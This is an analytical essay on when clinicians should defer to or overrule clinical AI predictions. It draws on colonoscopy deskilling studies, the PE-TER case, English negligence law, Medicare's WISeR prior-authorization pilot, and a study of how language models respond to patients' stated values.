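A doctor who can no longer read a scan without software has little basis for overruling the software. The main evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez also reviews, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still performed without AI. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the patients may also have changed, for example if the clinics began to use AI for those most likely to have adenomas.

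A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With AI | After |
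|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors did no better after they stopped using AI than they had at the start. The trial makes a decline as large as the Polish one look unlikely for its experienced doctors, but a smaller loss remains possible. The two studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish clinics had just adopted it.

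Learning with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though it included only six doctors. The evidence supports monitoring unaided skill, but not assuming that it will decline.

### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

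In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. According to Green, people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect of them, yet the policies make flawed systems look acceptable because an agency can say that a human has the final word. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame that human. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

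Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been free to overrule each alert, but this did not help them discover that the model was poor. As Sánchez points out, a clinician who sees alerts one patient at a time cannot judge how a model performs across a population.

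Green's criticism applies less neatly to the AI Act. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. On paper, then, a company cannot use a human overseer to excuse a bad system. But the article does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, and without that evidence a hospital could easily trust a safeguard that does not work.

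Defenders of oversight can reply that the experiments tested poor designs. Asking a doctor to check every output of a system that is usually right is a bad use of her attention, and there are other ways to involve her. Much of Green's argument is compatible with this reply, since Green also wants evidence for whatever form of oversight an agency uses. But the reply does not address the objection that some systems should not be used at all, however well people oversee them.

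### Better places for people

One alternative is selective referral, in which software decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 scans. Its confidence is high for 800 of them, and it gets 768 of those right (96%), but it gets only 132 of the other 200 right (66%). If doctors read those 200 instead and get 160 right (80%), the total number of correct readings rises from 900 to 928. The doctors can also spend five times as long on each scan as they could if they read all 1,000.

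The drawback is that nobody checks the 800 confident readings, 32 of which are wrong. On Liu and Liu's scale, the hospital has delegated those readings and is no longer using the program as decision support. The arrangement also works only if the program is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The clot program that judged patients by their ward might have been just as confident about the man who walked the corridors. A hospital should therefore have doctors check a random sample of the confident cases too. If the error rate among them rose from 4% to 20%, a sample of 50 would contain about ten errors instead of two.

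A Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, tested a cautious version of this idea with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Sánchez reports that the new arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. The trial did not test the software alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added. Sánchez suggests that AI may help more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. The proposed explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot, while checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one.

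Another option is to review decisions only when someone appeals. Reviewers can then focus on cases where a person has a specific objection, perhaps because he knows something that is missing from his record. This suits decisions that people notice and that a hospital can reverse, such as refusing someone a place on a treatment programme. It would work badly for the clot program, because a patient wrongly rated low risk has no reason to complain until he has a clot, and an appeal cannot undo a bleed.

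There is little evidence that training is enough to solve this problem. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six written cases. For some of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the model's advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. This happened even though consulting the model was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants did so. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

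Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share the work of monitoring, because they can see patterns across thousands of patients. But they can miss errors if they monitor only totals. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI labelled six, seven, six and five recordings as abnormal in the four blocks, and the true number was always five. In the last block it called every healthy heart abnormal and every abnormal heart healthy, so its total was correct. A dashboard that only counted abnormal results would have made the worst block look like the best. To detect the errors, the hospital would have needed to compare some of the AI's answers with a more reliable test, such as an ultrasound of the heart.

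### What a hospital could measure

Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians overrule a system as a possible safety indicator. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients and is wrong about 10 of them, and two doctors each overrule it ten times. Dr A overrules eight wrong answers and two right ones, which raises the number of correct answers from 90 to 96. Dr B overrules one wrong answer and nine right ones, which lowers it to 82. Both have an overrule rate of 10%, but Dr B does no better than someone who overruled the program for every tenth patient without looking at the case.

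A hospital therefore needs two rates: how often doctors overrule the program when it is wrong, and how often they do so when it is right. In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the consultant Mark Neely suggests that organisations measure the first by putting known errors into the work that people review and counting how many they catch. The doctor who signs forty prescriptions without reading them would catch none. A hospital could run this test safely with old cases whose outcomes it knows. It would need a fair number of them, because a doctor who catches 12 errors out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%.

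The hospital could compare how doctors alone, the program alone and the two together perform on the same cases. Repeating the test of doctors alone every year would show whether they were losing their skill. The hospital could also run a drill with a version of the program that gets steadily worse, and record how long someone takes to report the problem.

Overruling also has to have an effect. The hospital could count how often cancelling an order stopped it before the patient received the first dose. It could also ask doctors whether they had ever followed advice they thought was wrong, and why. If many say they were afraid of being sued, doctors have little power to overrule the system in practice.

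All the trials above scored doctors on factual or clinical accuracy, so they cannot show whether doctors respond to what a patient values. To test that, a hospital could send each doctor two actors playing the pneumonia patient, with the same record and the same 20% risk of a clot. One would say that a bleed is twice as bad as a clot and the other that it is three times as bad, but only if the doctor asks. If both leave with the same prescription, the hospital should find out whether the doctor asked.

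## When a clinician's judgement should yield to a prediction

A doctor who has the power to overrule a program still has to decide when to use it, and sometimes other people make that decision for her. Suppose the clot program advises an anticoagulant and the doctor would rather wait. Her judgement can yield in three ways:

- She chooses to defer. She thinks the program is more likely to be right, so she prescribes the drug, and she can stop it tomorrow if something changes.
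- The hospital requires it. A protocol obliges doctors to follow the program, or the ordering software rejects any other choice.
- An outside body refuses her plan. She may want to keep the patient in for monitoring, for example, but his insurer's software rates this as unnecessary and the insurer will not pay.

The hospital's rule and the insurer's refusal are overrides. They need a stronger justification than voluntary deference because a doctor who chooses to defer can still react to new information, and an override prevents that unless it includes an exception.

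### Dr Parker and PE-TER

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine voluntary deference through a case they drafted with clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung.

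Up to 30% of people with an untreated clot in the lung may die. But some studies suggest that clots as small as this one do not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. The evidence is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

PE-TER is an imaginary program that the hospital's doctors have used for more than five years. It can recommend monitoring without drugs, a short course of anticoagulants, a full dose, or a stronger drug that dissolves clots, and its recommendations are about as good as the doctors' own. PE-TER recommends the full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about anticoagulants after a bad experience with them.

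Under a rule of deference, Dr Parker would prescribe the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues attribute such a rule to Bjerring and Busch, and a milder form of it to Grote and Berens. Grote and Berens imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm disagreeing about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. They thought that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because its developers had probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts.

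If five doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. An algorithm that reproduced the majority's verdict would deserve more trust than any one of the five. The advantage shrinks if the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, and the algorithm may not reproduce their verdict on an unusual patient.

None of this gives Dr Parker much reason to defer to PE-TER. The duty that Bjerring and Busch describe applies to systems that surpass doctors, and PE-TER only matches them. Its output is also a recommendation, so it depends on a judgement about how bad a bleed is. Dr Parker also has information that PE-TER lacks, because she has seen how stable the patient is and heard what the patient fears. In Pozzi and colleagues' account, PE-TER recommends the full dose because it worked best for other stable and otherwise healthy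 patients. This patient has kidney disease and has bled before, so Dr Parker would be right to distrust advice based on that comparison.

The case therefore shows that doctors should not defer to every system, which few people would deny. It does not test the stronger claim that a doctor should accept a scan reading from a system with a better record than hers. Bjerring and Busch allow that a doctor's practical know-how may excuse her from following a superior system. Pozzi and colleagues object that this makes the doctor justify herself and treats her know-how as second-rate. It seems fair to ask her to justify disagreeing about whether a scan shows a clot once the system has the better record. But that record cannot settle whether to treat the clot, so the burden of justifying that decision should not fall on her alone.

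### Letting the doctor overrule

The opposite approach gives Dr Parker the last word. Pozzi and colleagues find it in the AI Act, in guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, and in the Montreal Declaration, which calls for a human to make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life. They complain that such texts rarely explain when a doctor should overrule the AI; one international guideline, FUTURE-AI, gives only "when necessary" as the condition.

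They also think that a doctor who simply overrules PE-TER loses any benefit its advice had. Dr Parker might instead choose a short course of the drug, as a compromise between the two plans. This second complaint seems unfair to the guidelines, because a doctor who may set advice aside may also follow it in part. The guidelines allow her to overrule PE-TER but do not require her to do so whenever she disagrees.

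Overruling can do harm, of course. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that few people have studied comparable harm in medicine. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* offers some evidence. In 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times:

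| Response to the AI's different diagnosis | Number | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 395 | 379 (96%) |
| Rejected it | 104 | 33 (32%) |

Professors of otology rejected the AI's advice more often than junior doctors did, and were right in 11 of 26 rejections. The most junior doctors were right in 8 of 48. Accepting the advice might not have prevented every error, because the AI may have been wrong in some of the same cases. Still, two in three rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, and the clinicians were judging images, so they had little chance to know anything the AI did not. This suggests that a doctor in this position needs a better reason to reject the advice than confidence in her own judgement.

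### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which a hospital may use AI for second opinions, but another doctor must look at the case if the AI contradicts the doctor in charge. They think two doctors can explain their beliefs to each other and share responsibility for the result, and that a doctor can do neither with an AI.

The earlier example shows what the rule could achieve. The system read 90 of every 100 scans correctly, the clinician read 80 correctly, and they disagreed about 26. Suppose a second clinician, also right 80% of the time, settles those 26, and all three make their errors independently. The second clinician would settle about 21 correctly, for a total of about 93 correct readings, compared with 90 for the system alone. But doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. If the second clinician always sided with the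 first, the total would fall to 80, and the hospital would do better to follow the system.

The rule also does not cover the two patients about whom the clinician and the system agree and are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand replied to Kempt and Nagel that agreement needs as much scrutiny as disagreement, and wanted a second human opinion in either case. They have a point, since agreement reassures people. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, cardiologists said they would rely on an AI that confirmed their own view. But getting a second opinion on every agreement would add 74 reviews per hundred patients for a chance to catch two errors. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would take less work and would at least show how common such errors are.

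In Dr Parker's case, Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, when treatment for a clot in the lung has to start promptly, and that another doctor might suggest a third treatment. The objection about time is weak here because Dr Parker plans to wait and watch, so a ten-minute call to a blood specialist wouldn't delay anything she intended to do. The other objection is better, because a third opinion could leave her with three plans and no way to choose between them.

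### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues think all these approaches share a mistake, which is to treat a disagreement as a contest that either the doctor or the AI must win. They borrow a definition from the philosopher Arnon Keren, on which an authority gives you a reason to disregard other evidence you may have. If PE-TER were an authority in this sense, Dr Parker would have to ignore what the patient told her. If she were the authority, she could ignore PE-TER. They reject both, and would first ask where the disagreement comes from. For PE-TER, the main possibilities are these:

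| Source | How it might arise | What Dr Parker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PE-TER used the scan but not the history of bleeding | Find out what it used, and add what is missing |
| Weight of the evidence | Both know about the bleed, but PE-TER gives it less weight | Check how similar patients fared, or ask a specialist |
| Values | Both expect the same risks, but disagree about how bad a bleed would be | Ask the patient |

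How much the recommendation should affect her judgement depends on whether PE-TER received the history of bleeding. If it didn't, its advice is what anyone would expect from the scan alone, and gives her little reason to change her mind. If it had the full history and still recommended the full dose, she should find out why, because that is surprising. Perhaps patients with a single old bleed do better on the drug than she assumes.

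Disagreements of the first kind occur in practice. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review of AI in cancer care, reports several studies in which teams of specialists rejected an AI's advice for legitimate reasons that nobody had entered into the system, such as the patient's other illnesses, bad reaction to an earlier drug, or preferences.

A disagreement can also be a sign that a case is hard. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, AI systems and anaesthetists rated how fit imaginary patients were for an anaesthetic. They disagreed mostly about the patients on whom the anaesthetists disagreed with one another. In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma want designers to make use of this. Software could show how uncertain its estimate is, and flag when a recommendation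 depends on something only the patient can supply. But a disagreement may also just mean that the software has broken, as in the heart-sound experiment, where the AI ended up wrong about every recording.

Many doctors already respond in more ways than the three approaches allow. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* surveyed cardiologists on what they would do if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. They most often said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or review the patient's records.

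The proposal has two weak points. First, it favours compromise. If the clot is dangerous, as PE-TER predicts, a short course of the drug may end too soon, and if it is harmless, as Dr Parker believes, even a short course risks a bleed without any benefit. Second, it concludes that hospitals should not have a standard procedure for all disagreements. A doctor on a night shift needs to know what to do next, and asking where the disagreement comes from would be a good first step in such a procedure.

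### What the law asks of a doctor who disagrees

Dr Parker may also wonder whether a court would blame her for refusing to defer. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines this question in English law, which has long had a test for cases where doctors disagree.

Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In that case, a patient was severely injured by convulsions during electroconvulsive therapy, after the staff had neither given relaxant drugs nor held the patient down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to take these precautions, and the court did not find the hospital negligent.

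*Bolitho* (1997) added that a court can reject this opinion if it has no logical basis. A child had died after a doctor failed to insert a breathing tube, and the judges found the professional opinion in the doctor's favour reasonable. In *Marriott* (1999), a doctor's decision not to refer a patient for tests was found logically indefensible, even though serious harm was unlikely. The court's power to reject professional opinion matters for AI because a whole profession can be slow to adopt a better method.

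Dr Parker would probably pass these tests. Guidelines allow monitoring, other responsible doctors would choose it, and the earlier bleed is a logical reason for it. She would also have to discuss the full dose with the patient, because *Montgomery* (2015) requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and any risks that would matter to them.

It is harder to say what would happen if a system were clearly better than doctors. Berz mentions a Microsoft diagnostic system that was up to 85% accurate on case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter of that. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably superior, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of diagnosis. The law firm Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* also describes a duty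 to use effective AI, or even defer to it, as "not a great leap".

Berz disagrees, for four reasons, that a doctor should defer to a system just because its statistics are better. Doctors often cannot tell how likely a system is to be wrong about a particular patient, since official approval of medical AI guarantees less than approval of a drug does. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it. Better average results can also hide worse results for people with rare conditions or from ethnic minorities. Finally, Berz thinks a doctor must be able to justify a decision in terms other people can understand.

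The argument about the average doctor fits poorly with the law that Berz describes. English courts hold every doctor to the same objective standard, with no allowance for those less skilled than most. A poor diagnostician could hardly defend herself by saying that nobody had compared the program with her, because it would probably outperform her by more than it outperforms the average doctor. The argument can help only doctors who can show that they are better than average.

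In place of a duty based on statistics, Berz proposes one based on transparency, in two stages:

1. Before anyone uses the tool, doctors must be able to find out what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.
2. When it produces an output, they must be able to understand in clinical terms why. A bare "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not do. The screen might also show which features of the patient raised the risk, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

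The tool must also have official approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. If a tool meets all these conditions, Berz would expect doctors to use it and to engage with what it recommends. A doctor who departs from its recommendation must give a reason beyond mere unease, for example that the patient differs from those the tool was designed for.

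This is close to a rule of "follow it or explain", and Berz disagrees with Froomkin's side less than it first appears. Berz accepts that using a reliable system may one day be part of ordinary competence. The main disagreement is over whether the duty begins when a machine proves superior or when an institution has checked and endorsed it. Waiting for an institution means that some patients miss a correct diagnosis. But a doctor cannot evaluate every vendor's claims herself, and it would be unfair to blame her for not doing so.

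Requiring an explanation of each output seems too strict for narrow questions of fact. Suppose an opaque program has read thousands of scans at this hospital, and later tests have confirmed that it is right far more often than the radiologists. Under Berz's test, a radiologist who ignored it and missed a clot might have breached no duty, only because the program could not explain its output. A long, well-checked record seems reason enough to take a reading seriously. The requirement is much more convincing for treatment advice like PE-TER's, where a doctor who does not know the reasons cannot tell whether they apply to her patient.

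Doctors may also be liable for following a system. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that British medical defence organisations tell doctors to treat AI as "just another tool" and not to count on its faults as a defence. According to Berz, following an endorsed tool is normally reasonable, but not if other evidence clearly contradicts it.

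A doctor who could face a claim whichever way she decides should at least write down her reasons. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements required by law, so the court looked more favourably on the evidence of the worker who sued. Berz suggests that courts could treat missing records of an AI's output in the same way, so people who use an opaque system might not be allowed to rely on its opacity as a defence.

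### When the hospital makes the rule

A hospital could go further and order its doctors to follow PE-TER, but it would then be taking over part of the decision and should take over the responsibility too. English law already points in that direction. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies to doctors who use AI, and that NHS trusts have a "non-delegable" duty of care. This means that a trust remains legally responsible for a patient's care even if it has someone else provide it.

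Hospitals can slow down a doctor who disagrees with the program's advice without taking the decision away from her. They can make her type in a reason first, require a second signature, or hold her order for an hour while a pharmacist checks it.

A hospital's rule has to allow broken-leg exceptions without letting doctors claim them too freely. A sensible rule would let doctors override the prediction when they can name a fact that others can check, but not merely because they feel sure. Berz also suggests sending cases to human review automatically when the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low, and having standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists handle disputes. A panel could review the rule every few months, but it would be far too slow to decide an urgent case such as a clot in the lung.

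### Medicare's WISeR pilot

An outside body can block a doctor's plan without meeting the patient. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a large pilot of this on 1 January 2026, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that traditional Medicare had rarely made doctors ask permission before a procedure. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now do so for procedures including steroid injections, nerve stimulation and some back and neck surgery.

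Six private technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial and so formally makes each decision to refuse. But that clinician works for a company with an interest in the result, and people who check a machine's output often miss its errors.

According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but this does not deter wrong refusals if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and has to return it after a successful appeal. If only one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, the company still earns an average of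 $90 per wrong refusal. To bring that average down to zero, CMS would have to charge a further $900 for each overturned refusal, since 0.9 × $100 = 0.1 × $900.

CMS does have other ways to discipline the companies, and it used them early. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters became public on 27 October because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients. Cohen writes for the EFF, which criticises the programme, and the reports do not show how often harm happened. But CMS's own letters confirm serious problems. It is less clear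 how many came from AI and how many from companies that were not ready.

A backlog also bypasses the human review, because patients go without the treatment while their requests wait and nobody has to sign a denial. The companies might even profit from patients who give up, since their pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim.

Federal officials defend the pilot as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Their argument has some merit. Yaver (2026), who rejects the pilot, explains in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order too many. This means a doctor who is paid for each injection is not impartial when deciding whether a patient needs one.

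The pilot has changed what doctors do. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

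This is good evidence that the pilot reduces these procedures, but not that the ones it refuses wouldn't have helped. If 1,000 injections became 850, the missing 150 might all have been useless, or some might have let people walk without pain. Experts generally consider the targeted procedures low-value, though Levin-Scherz notes that some patients might benefit. To find out which patients were worse off, researchers would have to follow the people who were refused and measure their pain. Judging the pilot by the number of procedures has the same flaw as judging NarxCare by the fall in opioid prescriptions.

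A House committee took a step towards blocking the pilot in June (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). But on 16 July the Senate defeated a Democratic attempt to end it in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running when CMS's letters came out in October.

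### Conditions for an override

These cases suggest five conditions that an institution should meet before it lets a prediction override a clinician:

1. The question is one of fact, such as whether a scan shows a clot, and not how to weigh one harm against another.
2. Someone independent of the vendor has tested the system on patients like this one, and it did better than the clinicians it will override.
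3. The clinician has no relevant information that the system lacks, or can enter it and have it count.
4. People can reverse the override before it does serious harm.
5. The clinician or the patient can appeal to a person who has the authority to change the result and will answer in time.

A doctor who defers voluntarily can manage with less. She needs some reason to believe that the system is right about this patient, but she is her own court of appeal. Applied to actual and imagined overrides, the conditions give these results:

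| Override | Fact | Tested | No missing information | Reversible | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering software holds a dose that is too high for failing kidneys | Mostly | Easy to test | Usually | Yes | Yes, a call to the pharmacist |
| The program's reading of a scan becomes final | Yes | Possible | Usually | Only until someone acts on it | Only if a radiologist can reopen it |
| Dr Parker must follow PE-TER | No | Not shown to be better than doctors | No | A bleed is not | Not unless the hospital adds one |
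| WISeR refuses a back operation | Partly | No good evidence yet | Often not | Yes, but not the months of pain | Yes, but it may be slow |

The case for letting the software override the doctor is strongest in the kidney example. The software has a recent blood test, the safe dose depends mostly on facts, and the doctor can get the order released in a few minutes if she has a special reason. The override also only blocks a drug. Holding back a risky drug for ten minutes is usually easier to justify than forcing a doctor to give it, although even ten minutes may be too long for a patient who urgently needs it.

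Making the program's reading of a scan final would be defensible only if the rule were modified. A hospital could require a second radiologist to review any scan in which the program detects a clot before anyone files it as normal. This requirement would override the first radiologist's decision to close the case, but not her opinion of the scan.

PE-TER fails nearly all of these conditions, but Dr Parker can still have a duty to look at its advice, find out why it differs from her judgement and write down her reasons. The hospital can enforce this duty without making the advice binding. Strict conditions also don't have to waste good predictions. If the system is better at some factual part of the problem, such as estimating how likely the clot is to grow, she should normally use that estimate in her own decision.

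WISeR reviews involve both facts and value judgements. A reviewer can check whether a patient has already tried physiotherapy, but not whether avoiding an operation is worth six more months of pain, and the reviewer has never met the patient. Medicare may still decide what it pays for, since the money is limited and other people provide it. But it would be more honest for Medicare to publish a rule that it will not cover a procedure at all than to find that a particular patient does not need it.

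The pilot also suggests a sixth condition, that whoever imposes the override should not earn more by refusing requests. CMS could meet it without changing the software, by paying the companies a flat fee for each review and checking a sample of their decisions. It could also count a request as approved if nobody answers within a fixed number of days. Some wasteful procedures would then be approved, but a company could no longer refuse a patient by leaving the request unanswered.

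## When a prediction may prevail over a patient's judgement

Medicare can refuse to pay for a back operation, but it cannot make anyone have one. A patient has a stronger claim than a doctor to make the final decision, because it concerns the patient's own body.

Paternalism means acting in someone's best interests against that person's expressed preference. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Soft paternalism concerns people who cannot properly judge their own interests because they lack the ability to decide or the information they need. Hard paternalism overrides someone who is competent and well informed.

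Suppose the pneumonia patient refuses the anticoagulant because he thinks he could never stop taking it. That is a factual error, and the doctor can correct it. But if he refuses because he thinks a bleed is three times as bad as a clot, there is no error to correct. The program can estimate how likely each outcome is, but not how much he should mind each one, so giving him the drug anyway would be hard paternalism.

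The definition of soft paternalism groups misinformed patients with patients who cannot decide, although they need different things. A misinformed patient needs information, and once he has it the decision is his again. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, a summary of a clinical trial, notes that patients often overestimate how much resuscitation helps. Fewer than 20% of patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive, and about 40% of the survivors have neurological problems, so at most about 12 in 100 survive without them. Some people who had asked for resuscitation will change their minds when they hear this and others will still want the chance, but the doctor has no reason to override either group.

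### The right to refuse and the right to know

English law gives competent adults wide authority to refuse treatment. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal said their reasons may be rational, irrational or even non-existent. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to presume that an adult can decide, and an unwise decision is not enough to rebut that presumption. Anyone who claims that a patient lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not.

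This holds even if the program is accurate. If it could predict with 99% confidence that the pneumonia patient will have a clot, he would have a very good reason to take the drug, but the prediction would not be evidence about his ability to decide.

Patients can make little use of the right to refuse if they don't know what they are choosing between. *Montgomery* (2015) concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes, whose baby was likely to be large. There was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and the obstetrician thought that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of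 reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The second half of that test is difficult for software to apply. Most people might ignore a 1% risk of a slight tremor in one hand, but a violinist would not, and a program that has only her blood tests cannot take her occupation into account. The test also seems to cover more than side effects. If a program recommends one treatment over another because its designers cared only about survival, a patient who cares about something else would presumably want to know that.

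### Rankings with hidden values

McDougall (2019) raised this problem about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for ranking cancer treatments, in *Computer knows best?*. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, the system ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life.

Suppose treatment X gives a woman 24 months to live, 10 of them with severe side effects, and treatment Y gives her 18 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. A ranking by length of life puts X first. Let *w* be the value she places on a month with severe side effects, compared with 1 for a good month. The two treatments are then worth

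- X: 14 + 10*w*
- Y: 16 + 2*w*

They are equal when *w* is 0.25. If she thinks a bad month is worth less than a quarter of a good one, Y is better for her, but she may never find this out if her doctor presents X as the top-ranked treatment.

McDougall warned that fixed and covert value judgements could return medicine to a more paternalistic form of care. This does not quite fit the definition of paternalism, because the woman never gets the chance to express a preference that someone could override. In some ways that is worse than an open override, since a patient who knows she has been overridden can at least object.

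McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's values and goals and help clinicians discuss them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* considers this unnecessary as long as doctors understand what a system is designed to achieve, explain it to patients, and ask what matters to them. That could work for the woman with cancer if her doctor knows how the program ranks treatments and has time to discuss Y, but not if the program lists only the three treatments with the longest survival and Y comes fourth.

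Language models can take a patient's values into account without being specially designed to, but it is unclear how much those values change their advice. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Basu then added statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated their own advice from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

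The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, depending on the model. (Basu's paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but 0.5 to 1.1 out of 4 is about 13% to 27%.) In cases where Basu could say in advance which way the advice should move, Gemini 3 Pro's advice moved that way 63% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did every time. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned made its advice slightly less responsive to them.

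This was a pilot with two cases, and companies have since released newer models. Nobody can say how much the patient's wishes should have changed the advice. A patient with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need to hear that he should have a heart test, so a small shift may be correct. But the experiment does show that a doctor should not treat a model's statement that it considered the patient's wishes as evidence that those wishes changed its advice. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's advice averaged 3.5 on the scale, while that of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0. A hospital that picks one of these models therefore also chooses how aggressive the advice will be for patients whose preferences nobody asks about.

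### Patients who misjudge their own future

A harder case is a patient who knows the medical facts but is wrong about how he will feel. Suppose a 60-year-old man with failing kidneys refuses dialysis, which would keep him alive, because he is sure that three days a week attached to a machine would make him miserable. A program trained on thousands of dialysis patients predicts an 80% chance that in a year he will say his life is good.

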